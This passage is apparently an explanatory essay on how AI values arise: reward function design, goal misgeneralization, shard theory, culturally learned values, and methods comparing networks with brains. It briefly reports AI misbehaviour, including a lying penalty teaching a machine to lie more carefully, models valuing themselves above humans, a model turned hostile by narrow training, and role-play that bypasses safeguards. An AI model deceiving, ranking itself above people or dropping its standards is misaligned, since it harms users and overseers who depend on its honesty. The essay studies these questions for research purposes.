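Byrnes says his confidence falls as the proposal becomes more specific. He is sure of the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly comfortable with the shift of attention, and describes the circuits for particular social feelings as speculative. Nobody has identified the cells that would register whether someone is a friend or an enemy. Mouse experiments found hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and for mating, which suggests that social drives can have innate circuits, but the experiments didn't test his explanation of sympathy. Rats free trapped companions only when they feel friendly towards them. That fits his proposal, though Byrnes admits the rats may simply find a happy squeak rewarding.

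In a study by psychologists at the University of Southern California, people came to care more about someone whose happiness had accompanied rewards for themselves, and they continued to care after the rewards stopped, according to USC Dornsife. This could mean that sympathy is learned rather than produced by an innate drive. The result also fits Byrnes's account of an innate drive, because he expects people to class someone as a friend when good things happen in that person's company. To distinguish between these explanations, an experiment would have to show whether the rewards created the participants' concern or directed an existing capacity towards a new person.

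### Is the reward function really at the top level?

The predictor in the nurse's brain updates only while she is attending to her own body. When she attends to the patient, it still responds but doesn't update. If it kept updating, her sympathy would disappear. Suppose the predictor signals a displeasure of 6 when she sees a patient in pain, while she herself feels fine. The correct value for her own body is 0, so if the predictor corrected half its error each time, its signal would fall from 6 to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. It would learn to distinguish other people's pain from hers and stop responding to theirs.

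Two machines could therefore have the same innate detectors, the same formula for sympathy and the same patients, yet one would become callous because its predictor never stopped learning. This difference is at the algorithmic level, as are the brief shift of attention and the choice of which cortical signals each predictor receives.

Byrnes could reply that the predictors are part of the reward function, so describing them is still describing the objective. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it means engineers can no longer write down the goal and leave the method open, which was the main attraction of working at the top level. The reward depends on what the agent is thinking, and what it can think depends on how it learns. Keramati and Gutkin's formula for thirst avoids this problem because it refers only to the state of the body, but no similar formula could refer directly to a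 friend's disappointment.

Engineers may still need to copy only a modest amount of the brain's algorithm. They would need the connections between the learner and the drives, and the rules for when those connections change. The sketch doesn't depend on exactly how the cortex learns its patterns, which is the detail Byrnes hopes will stay unknown for longest.

Programmers might not need the brain's solution. Evolution had to attach drives to concepts that didn't exist yet, whereas a programmer can train a model first, find the pattern that represents human wellbeing, and attach a reward to it. Byrnes has sketched such a plan, though he calls it mediocre. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, so the pattern that represented wellbeing on the first day might represent something else a year later.

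Byrnes wants researchers to treat such questions as a field of their own, **reward function design**. He remarks in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. One of his examples is a penalty for lying, which in practice applies only when someone catches the lie, so it may teach a machine to lie more carefully. According to Byrnes, people can feel guilty about lies that nobody has discovered because their rewards respond to thoughts as well as to consequences. Whether such guilt would restrain an agent much more powerful than the people around it is a separate question. To build it in, a designer would need a signal that distinguishes the thought "I am deceiving her" from the machine's other thoughts, and continues to do so as the machine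 learns.

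## How much do values depend on what a mind learns?

An engineer who copied the human reward function exactly still couldn't predict what the machine would come to want. An agent learns from rewards only in the situations it encounters, and pursuing any of several goals can earn it the same reward there. The goal it acquires depends on how it learns and what happens to it, and some researchers think these matter more than the drives built into the reward function.

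### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it, rewarding them only for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agents dodged obstacles as well as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

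This is **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to teach. Nothing was wrong with the reward function. An agent whose goal was to get coins and one whose goal was to go right would both have scored 10 on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The ambiguity is similar to the one an observer faces when inferring rewards from behaviour, but here it affects the learner itself.

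A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that the coin mattered little. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels, the agent got the relocated coin 59.13% of the time. A program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it 55.50% of the time, by bumping into it.

In CoinRun the problem is easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent seek them anywhere. But these researchers knew which two goals coincided in training. Someone training a care robot might not notice that, in every training case, what pleased the patient was also good for the patient.

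*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a fix that doesn't rely on the designer noticing the problem. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right averages up to 9.99 points, against 10 for a coin-seeker, so training on the average barely penalises it. On the odd level, its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is the full 10. Training to minimise the largest regret therefore concentrates on that level. In experiments with simple grid worlds, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary randomised training, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. They can help only if the training program can generate the odd level.

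In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned it nothing. This is closer to something people do, since those who grew up poor sometimes keep saving after they have enough money.

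### What the agent learned first

The order of an agent's experiences also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to walk through small mazes to an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then offered each agent every pair from 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

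The agents' preferences were mostly orderly, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the agents chose by the Boltzmann rule, in which the gap between two scores determines how often an agent picks one object over the other. Under this rule, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, should pick A over C about 88% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing.

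Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, and they affected what the agent learned next. A simple version of the 1972 animal-learning model that inspired Brown and Young shows how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose an agent already values redness at 8 and now earns 10 for reaching red plus signs, so its prediction is 2 too low. If the error is split equally between colour and shape, the value of redness rises to 9 and the plus shape is worth only 1. An agent with no history would have an error of 10 and end up valuing each at 5. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

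It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. Brown and Young's agents mostly chose by shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose by colour, taking the gem, in 89% of 102 trials. Both groups used the same learning algorithm on images of mazes.

These are tiny programs in toy worlds, but they expose a gap in Marr's levels, which describe how a system works but not its history. Two agents can have the same objective, the same learning procedure and the same kind of chip, and still pursue different things because one of them encountered red crosses before black rings. An engineer who copied the brain's design at all three levels would have a mind like a newborn's, without the experience that shapes an adult's values.

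### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed **shard theory**, an account of human values that gives this history a central place. It defines a value as an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that becomes active in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Eventually the person has a "shard" that favours the friend's company whenever the occasion arises.

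The reward circuit in this example responds to a smile, but the person ends up caring about a friend. People also don't want everything that would be rewarding. Someone who has never taken cocaine may not want to, even though it would be rewarding, because no past reward has strengthened the thoughts that lead to taking it. A person also has many shards, and different situations activate different ones, so someone may well be generous at home and ruthless at work.

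Byrnes partly agrees. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says that to predict whether someone will take cocaine, we should ask whether the thought of taking it appeals to her, rather than how much reward would follow. He also doesn't think that people's goals are copies of their reward function. He disagrees about how tightly the reward function constrains those goals in the long run.

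### What genes can't point to

Turner argues from the symbol grounding problem that innate drives must be fairly simple. The problem is that genes can't specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will come to represent a learned concept. Genes can wire up a detector for cute faces because signals from the eye arrive along predictable routes, but Turner argues that they can't do the same for thoughts about death or about cheating on a partner.

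Turner doubts that such concepts develop in a similar enough place in everyone for genes to specify the place, because the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, and they would lack whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. He puts the chance that genes can pick out several thoughts of this kind at about 3%.

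Byrnes responds to the same problem by looking for a mechanism, and points to learned predictors that send signals to the brainstem. Turner infers that little is innate beyond simple drives and learning rules. One critic objected that evolution had built systems for regulating fear, hunger and sex through the body long before the cortex existed. On this view, a cortex that learns to predict signals from the body is automatically tied to those systems, which is why thinking about a menacing stranger with a weapon can make someone afraid. Turner granted that he should have discussed this, but questioned whether anyone knows that this link works for the concepts that matter. It seems more plausible for fear than for justice, which has no obvious bodily signal.

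### Values learned from talk

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, goes further than Pope and Turner. He thinks most of what we call human values consists of linguistic concepts that people absorb from their culture by learning to predict it.

1. The cortex learns to predict what people say and do. Since people praise and blame one another constantly, concepts such as fairness and loyalty are useful for prediction, and a child acquires them whether or not she cares about them.
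2. These concepts become attached to reward. Adults praise her for being fair, and "fair" keeps company with words like "good" that already have pleasant associations.
3. She develops habits of thought that apply the concepts, such as asking herself whether a plan is fair to everyone.

A concept, its link to reward and the habits built around it can change at different rates. A man may reject the religion of his childhood and still feel that idleness is a sin. Millidge also expects approval to spread between concepts that people often hear together, and thinks most propaganda works this way.

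Millidge argues that culture has so much influence because innate rewards leave a lot undecided. A starving person will look for food, but someone warm and well fed has to choose among thousands of things unrelated to hunger or cold, and falls back on what a person like her *should* do. Byrnes objected that well-fed people are still driven by status, which he puts in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge accepted that status is rewarding in itself, but pointed out that what earns it varies enormously between societies, so a drive for status could help produce a monk in one place and a banker in another.

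Millidge warns that his account is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects. Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, says that research on values has neglected how culture instils them, and offers a framework for it.

If Millidge is right, engineers could largely ignore the hypothalamus. An AI trained on human text would learn the concepts anyway, and the hard part would be getting them to motivate it. He sees this as an advantage because a machine could follow the values people profess without inheriting the drives that lead people to violate them. One of his readers worried that the values people talk about most may just be the ones that spread best, and that a machine built on them might put slogans ahead of people's interests.

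### Mammals raised by humans

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The mammalian part includes attachment, anger, playfulness and the pain of loss. They suggest giving an AI a mammalian core and letting it learn the rest from books, films and the internet. If it started with a sensible guess about what people want, it might need fewer examples of their behaviour and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. In effect, they propose using neuroscience to supply some of the assumptions that behaviour alone cannot.

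Evidence on whether this would work comes from people who have raised wolves and chimpanzees at home. These animals have a mammalian core and receive years of affection and human company. According to *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, such stories often end with somebody losing a limb. Sarma and Hay could say that the animals lacked human cognition, while Byrnes would say that they lacked human social drives. Since a chimpanzee lacks both, we can't tell from these stories which absence explains the outcome, but they show that mammalian drives plus a loving family are not enough.

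### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes accepts that experience shapes values. He proposes that the right social instincts plus the right life experience would produce an AI with prosocial goals, though he calls this somewhat oversimplified. But he holds that learning can only build on what a mind's drives make rewarding. A machine with no drive that responds to affection would gain no more from being raised in a loving family than a rock would.

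Byrnes also thinks the effects of upbringing tend to wear off. Twin and adoption research suggests that parenting style, short of abuse or neglect, has little lasting effect on adult personality. He explains this by comparing a parent's praise with the reward a child gets from her own thoughts. A parent may praise a child a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not even enjoy it. A child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding might have 3,000 of them a day, each rewarded at exactly the right moment. Later, new jobs, friends and romances let her try other ways of living and settle into those that suit her innate drives. He expects an AI that keeps learning after its release to settle into behavior that suits its own innate drives in the same way.

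*The heritability of human values* uses findings of this kind against shard theory, arguing that if experience builds values, genes should matter less as people get older. A defender replied that the innate reward system keeps influencing what people learn throughout their lives, so shard theory predicts no such decline. That seems right, but then heritability can't settle the dispute. Heritability studies also measure differences between people who mostly share a culture. If everyone in a country learned from their culture that slavery is wrong, this would be one of their most important values but would contribute nothing to the differences between them.

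Byrnes cites the rapid change in American attitudes to gay marriage to show that adults keep learning, but the example also suggests that what people learn shapes their values. Americans' innate drives can't have changed much in a few decades, so the same drives must be compatible with opposite views on a moral question. Byrnes acknowledges that people from very different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. He adds that an AI's childhood could matter more than a person's, because the AI might take irreversible actions, or rewrite itself, before its early desires had time to fade.

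That childhood could be awkward to provide. If a brain-like AI ran 1,000 times faster than a brain, it could get through 20 years of experience in about a week, but its human carers would still talk at human speed. Byrnes wonders whether it could learn mostly by watching sped-up videos of people.

### Language models as a test case

Language models have learned from a vast amount of human culture but have none of the human drives. If human-like values required those drives, we might expect the models to have no stable preferences, or very strange ones. They are an imperfect test, because developers also train them with rewards, often based on people's ratings of their answers.

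*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a numerical utility to each outcome. It concludes that the models have coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training data. More capable models also had more similar preferences, as one might expect if they were all learning from much the same culture. But most people would not endorse some of these preferences, and in some cases the models valued themselves above humans.

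Other researchers doubt that such methods measure anything so stable. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values language models express in surveys varied a great deal with the format of the question. People are sensitive to wording too, but a preference that disappears when someone rearranges the answers is a poor guide to what the model will do in practice.

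Even real coherence would be little evidence that a model's values are human. Brown and Young's maze agents had preferences that fitted a single scale about 90% of the time, but those preferences were about crosses and rings. Human values may be less orderly than the agents' preferences. Millidge points out that people contradict themselves, act against their principles and often don't know what they want, so a model with perfectly consistent utilities might resemble us less than a model with inconsistent ones.

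How a model generalises is more informative. Millidge noticed that an early version of ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that anyone had trained it on that request, and thought it had extended a broad association between politics and approval, much as people do. He also noted that users could get such models to abandon their usual standards through elaborate role-play. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The model had evidently learned what people consider good and bad, but narrow training could change which of the two it favoured.

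Byrnes, who sets language models aside because they learn mostly by imitation, adds that people choose whom to imitate and tend to choose those they admire. The distinction is fair, but in making it Byrnes concedes that a machine without human drives can choose much as people do in familiar situations. Part of his dispute with Millidge is about engineering. Byrnes, who studies the hypothalamus, told Millidge he would probably stop doing so if he expected general AI to develop from language models.

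### An experiment that could separate the views

A direct test would be to take a model that had learned considerate behaviour from human text, give it a long-running job with a reward that took no account of people, and let it keep learning. Considerate behaviour would have to reduce the model's reward. Brown and Young's agents kept their early preferences through a second stage of training, but that stage never penalised those preferences.

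Byrnes's view predicts that the agent's consideration for others will erode, because nothing in the reward function supports it. Shard theory suggests why it might last. A considerate agent seldom tries being callous, so it seldom receives the reward that would teach it to be callous, just as someone who avoids cocaine never learns how rewarding it is. Byrnes replies that people break out of such habits over a long life because they end up trying things they would not have chosen. The researchers could test this by varying how often the agent tries unfamiliar actions. If its consideration survived extensive exploration, engineers would have much less reason to copy the human drives. If it survived only in agents that rarely tried anything new, engineers would need to copy the drives or find a way to keep a capable machine from experimenting.

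## How are artificial networks compared with brains, and how similar are they?

Language models can choose much as people do without having human drives, but the choices alone don't show whether the models reach them the way people do. To study the internal processing, neuroscientists give a person and a network the same picture or sentence and compare the activity it produces in each. These comparisons concern the algorithmic level, but they show much more about the representations than about the procedure that uses them.

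Comparing a network with a brain is difficult because nobody knows which parts of one should correspond to which parts of the other. A network consists of units, each with a number for its activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in voxels, which are small blocks of brain tissue that each contain many neurons. Voxels don't line up exactly even between two people's brains.

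### Comparing what each system treats as alike

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues avoided this problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) by comparing the relationships between stimuli instead of the units. The method, RSA for short, has three steps:

1. Show the person and the network the same stimuli, and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces.
2. For every pair of stimuli, compute how much the two patterns differ. A common measure is 1 minus their correlation, which is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together and 1 for unrelated ones.
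3. Correlate the person's table of differences with the network's.

*Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* compares this to asking whether São Paulo and Madison, Wisconsin, have similar layouts. São Paulo is far larger, but size doesn't determine how either city is arranged.

Suppose the stimuli are pictures of a glass, a jug, a nurse and a patient, which make six pairs. The differences in this example are invented.

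| Pair | Brain | Network | Brain rank | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, jug | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse, patient | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Jug, patient | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Glass, patient | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Glass, nurse | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Jug, nurse | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6 | 4 |

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing only the order of the differences, because a scanner may stretch some of them and compress others. The ranks disagree by 2 for two of the pairs and agree for the rest, so the usual formula for a rank correlation gives

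$$1 - \frac{6 \times (2^2 + 2^2)}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.77$$

Both systems separate people from containers, but they differ in some of the finer distinctions they make. Real studies use many more stimuli. For example, Nili and colleagues demonstrate the method on 92 images.

Because RSA ignores what individual units do, it can compare a network with a brain, or a human with a monkey, but it doesn't show how either system is laid out. Two systems could have identical tables even if one spread the difference between people and containers over thousands of cells and the other put it all in one.

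### Predicting the brain from the network

An **encoding model** is a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's activity. For each voxel, researchers look for the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces the voxel's responses:

$$\text{predicted response} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + b$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the activities of the units, and the regression fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. With 100 sentences, researchers might fit the weights on 80, predict the responses to the other 20, and correlate the predictions with the recorded responses. They then repeat this, holding out a different 20 each time. They test on new sentences because a regression with thousands of weights can fit almost any data used to fit it.

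Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not predict them perfectly. Researchers estimate a **noise ceiling**, the best score possible given the noise, and divide the network's raw score by it. If a network's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.16 and the ceiling is 0.32, its final score is 50%. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from how consistently a neuron responds to the same picture each time it appears, or from how well other people's responses predict one person's. With the second method, a score of 100% means that the network predicts a person's responses about as well as other people's brains do.

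A network can score well in an encoding model despite being mostly unlike a brain. If 50 of its 1,000 units carry all the useful information, the regression can give the other 950 a weight of zero.

Neither method shows whether a system favours or opposes what it represents, either. Brain cells might fire more than usual at kindness and less than usual at cruelty, while network units do the reverse. The activity patterns for kindness and cruelty would still be equally far apart in both systems, so RSA would find a perfect match. The encoding model would find one too, because it can multiply the network's activity by −1. Inferring rewards from behaviour left a similar ambiguity between a reward function and its negative. To resolve it here, researchers would have to find out what the activity does, such as whether it makes the system approach or avoid something.

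### Monkeys looking at pictures

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) set the pattern for later studies. The team recorded neural activity in two macaques, at 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and 128 sites in V4, the stage before it. The animals looked at 5,760 images of objects such as boats, faces and chairs against unrelated backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second.

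The researchers ran thousands of candidate networks on the same images. Networks that were better at categorising the objects also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks optimised for categorising, without any brain data. The researchers then built a network that categorised as well as people. It predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model, and one of its middle layers predicted 51.7% in V4.

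Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical model that identified every object's category perfectly, and it predicted IT activity less well than the network did. The network's similarity to the monkeys therefore didn't come only from labelling objects correctly. Two systems can agree on every label and still differ internally.

In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned such tests into a public scoreboard called **Brain-Score**. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes a typical set of its benchmarks. For the two earliest areas of visual cortex, networks have to predict the responses of 205 neurons to 315 images of textures. For V4 and IT, they have to predict recordings from 256 electrodes for 2,560 images. A behavioural benchmark uses 240 images to check whether a network confuses objects in the same way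 primates do.

### People reading sentences

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to language. They compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings from the brain's language network, a group of areas mostly in the left hemisphere. GPT2-xl, a version of a 2019 model that predicts the next word, matched the recordings best overall.

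| Recordings | People | Noise ceiling | GPT2-xl's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI while reading short passages | 10 | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Electrodes on the brain while reading sentences | 5 | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI while listening to stories | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

"Close to 100%" is relative to low ceilings, so it doesn't mean that the model reproduced the brain's handling of language. A perfect score on the first dataset means a correlation of about 0.32 with the recordings, which explains about a tenth of their variance. On the stories, GPT2-xl's correlation was only about 0.06. By comparison, the ceiling for recordings from monkey IT is about 0.82. The language recordings are too noisy to show whether a model also matches the brain activity they missed.

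Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Models that were better at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, did not. Schrimpf and colleagues conclude that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. If so, a shared objective has led to partly shared representations, which would give some reason to hope that copying the brain's objectives will also reproduce its algorithm.

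But GPT2-xl averaged about 51% across the three datasets before training, when its connections were still random. Much of its score came from its architecture, which combines each word with the words before it. Human values are mostly learned, so a score that is already high before training is weak evidence that a model has acquired them.

### Do more capable networks fit better?

In vision, the fit improves for a while and then levels off. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. They fitted curves to the scores, where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations:

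$$\text{neural score} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad \text{behavioural score} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

According to these curves, a thousandfold increase in computation, from $10^{20}$ to $10^{23}$ operations, raises the neural score only from 0.44 to 0.47, while the behavioural score rises from 0.47 to 0.65 and keeps climbing towards 1. If that continues, networks will eventually make almost exactly the mistakes that primates make without becoming much more like primates inside. They would match primates at the computational level, in the sense of the input-output function, but not at the algorithmic level.

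This behaviour is narrow, though, and on other measures more capable networks have become less like people. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that networks that recognise objects better often agree less with people about which things are similar.

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the work to eight datasets from macaques and humans and found the same levelling off with every type of recording. The table gives scores on the six larger datasets as a fraction of the ceiling, first with a separate regression for each subject and then with a more flexible method that shares information between subjects.

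| Recordings | Separate regressions | Shared method |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque electrodes | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Human fMRI, first dataset | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Human fMRI, second dataset | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Magnetic recordings from outside the head | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Electrical recordings from the scalp, first dataset | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Electrical recordings from the scalp, second dataset | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The question of how similar networks are to brains therefore has no single answer, even for vision, because the score depends so much on the recordings. Some of the shortfall also comes from the regression rather than the networks. Fitting the regression to more recordings improved the scores most, and on four of the six datasets the trend pointed to a perfect score with unlimited recordings. Training a network on the brain data helped much less. In one case it raised the average score from 0.529 to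 0.535, while object recognition accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

They also found that copying the brain's design helped a network match the brain early in training but gave it no lasting advantage. CORnet-S, a network whose feedback connections imitate those of the visual system, fitted the brain well after very little training. Vision transformers, which have no such resemblance built in, started far behind but could overtake it with enough data.

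For language, the evidence on size is mixed. In 2023, Richard Antonello and colleagues used fMRI from three people to compare models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest predicted brain activity about 15% better than the smallest. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through training and found that size didn't reliably affect how well a model predicted brain activity when each regression used the same number of features. This fit improved as the models learned grammar, but it was less closely related to their later gains in knowledge and reasoning. Once the models passed human proficiency at predicting words, further improvement at that task no longer improved the fit. Today's models are far beyond that point, so we can't assume that their greater ability has made them more brain-like.

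### Are networks converging on one picture of the world?

Capable networks might come to resemble brains without being designed to copy them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph of a nurse and a sentence about a nurse both come from the same world, so a vision model and a language model should represent that world in the same way if they become good enough at their tasks. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things.

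To test this, researchers can take 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they list the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption with a language model, then count how many image-caption pairs appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. Global tests, such as RSA, compare all the distances at once.

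*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that global tests favour large networks even when there is no real similarity. With enough units, two sets of random numbers look somewhat alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two networks with 30 layers each have 900 chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, measuring how similar the networks appeared when there was no real similarity, and using that score as the baseline.

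Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a common global measure of similarity and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and similarity no longer rose systematically with size. For the test of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models are increasingly alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent things. For example, two models might both place flattery close to a white lie but differ in how far they place each from fraud.

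Philosophers have questioned what the hypothesis means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. For example, units that respond to dogs, and also to foxes on dark nights, may represent dogs with occasional errors, or may represent "dog or fox" without error.

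*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains are part of the same convergence, whatever moves networks towards the shared representation should also improve their fit to brains. Results for vision partly support this. As networks grow, different designs come to fit brains about equally well, but the fit levels off. The networks may be converging on a representation that brains only partly share, although noisy recordings and imperfect regressions could also cause the levelling off.

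Even if machines and humans came to represent the world in exactly the same way, they could still have different aims. Byrnes, for example, describes sociopathic acquaintances who understood other people but didn't care about them in the usual way.

### Reward, emotion and moral judgement

Researchers have made far fewer comparisons between artificial networks and the brain systems that matter most for values. The eight datasets in the 2026 study all record responses to still images, and the 2021 study covered only the brain's language network. Most studies of reward, emotion and moral judgement are one-off projects that test a handful of artificial networks.

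Dopamine is the best-known link between AI and the brain's reward system. An algorithm that had improved game-playing programs led Dabney and colleagues to propose, in a 2020 study, that different neurons might predict different amounts of reward. They tested this idea about how neurons learn, but didn't measure whether a network's representations resembled a brain's.

In 2021, Logan Cross and colleagues scanned six people playing three Atari games and compared their brain activity with the layers of DQN, a game-playing program. The layers predicted activity along the visual pathway that guides movement, as far as the parietal cortex. Although DQN learns only from reward, the similarity was in how it represented the state of the game. The study didn't show that DQN resembles the brain circuits that make winning feel good.

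Work on emotion has a similar limitation. In 2019, Philip Kragel and colleagues adapted an image-recognition network to sort pictures by the emotions they evoke, and it could distinguish 11 categories. When 18 people viewed 112 emotional pictures in a scanner, activity in their visual cortex reflected the network's output. This suggests that the visual system picks out features that matter for emotion. The network could recognise a frightening picture, but nothing in it corresponded to being afraid. Grace Jang and Kragel later got closer to emotion by using vision networks to predict activity in the amygdala while people watched a full-length film.

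In 2024, Artem Karpov and colleagues compared language models with fMRI scans of people considering moral scenarios. They trained models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families on a set of ethical questions, on the scans, or on both. Larger models generally fitted the scans better, but none of this training significantly improved the fit. Models may be able to get better at moral questions without representing them more as people do, or the scans may have been too noisy to show an improvement.

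No study of this kind seems to have compared a network with the hypothalamus, where Byrnes places many of the innate drives. Its clusters of cells are small for an fMRI scanner, but better scanners wouldn't be enough. Vision researchers show the same picture several times and treat any change in the response as noise, which is reasonable because a chair looks much the same each time. But a glass of water is more attractive before a long drink than after it, and averaging the two responses would discard the effect of thirst. To compare motives, researchers would have to record the same person while thirsty and again after drinking, and check whether a network with its own equivalent of thirst changed in the same way.

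## What do high similarity scores show?

Suppose researchers did compare a thirsty network with a thirsty person and found a high similarity score. That would be evidence of a shared algorithm only if they had reason to think a network with a different algorithm would have scored lower. Critics have tested this by building systems that obviously work differently from a brain, including one that looks only at a small patch of each image and one that processes no language. Some score as well as networks that researchers had called brain-like.

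### Matching a monkey by reading a patch

RSA compares how far apart two systems place the same stimuli, whatever those distances are based on. If the stimuli are balloons, light bulbs and dogs, a system that responds only to shininess and one that responds only to overall shape will both put balloons near light bulbs and far from dogs. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect and shows that it can occur with real brain data.

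Researchers took images that macaques had viewed in an earlier experiment and added a small patch to each, positioned according to the object's category. Categories that the monkeys' IT cortex represented as similar got patches that were close together. A network trained on these images learned to classify them by the patch and ignore the object, and its accuracy fell to about chance when the patch was missing. With the patches in place, its RSA score with IT cortex equalled that of an ordinary network trained to recognise the objects. When the researchers instead trained a network on patches whose positions were unrelated to the monkeys' representations, the score was significantly lower.

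Dujmović and colleagues argue that even without such patches, ordinary image sets can have a similar structure that nobody planned. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture, so systems that use different features may still produce similar tables. The match can also disappear when the stimuli change. In a simplified example, two mathematical rules for measuring similarity gave closely matching results for a set of birds and bicycles but different results for a set of dogs and aeroplanes.

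Defenders of RSA have improved its statistics. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats the stimuli as a sample, so that conclusions apply to the whole population of stimuli. This guards against a lucky choice of pictures, but not against a correlation that holds throughout the population, such as shiny things tending to be round.

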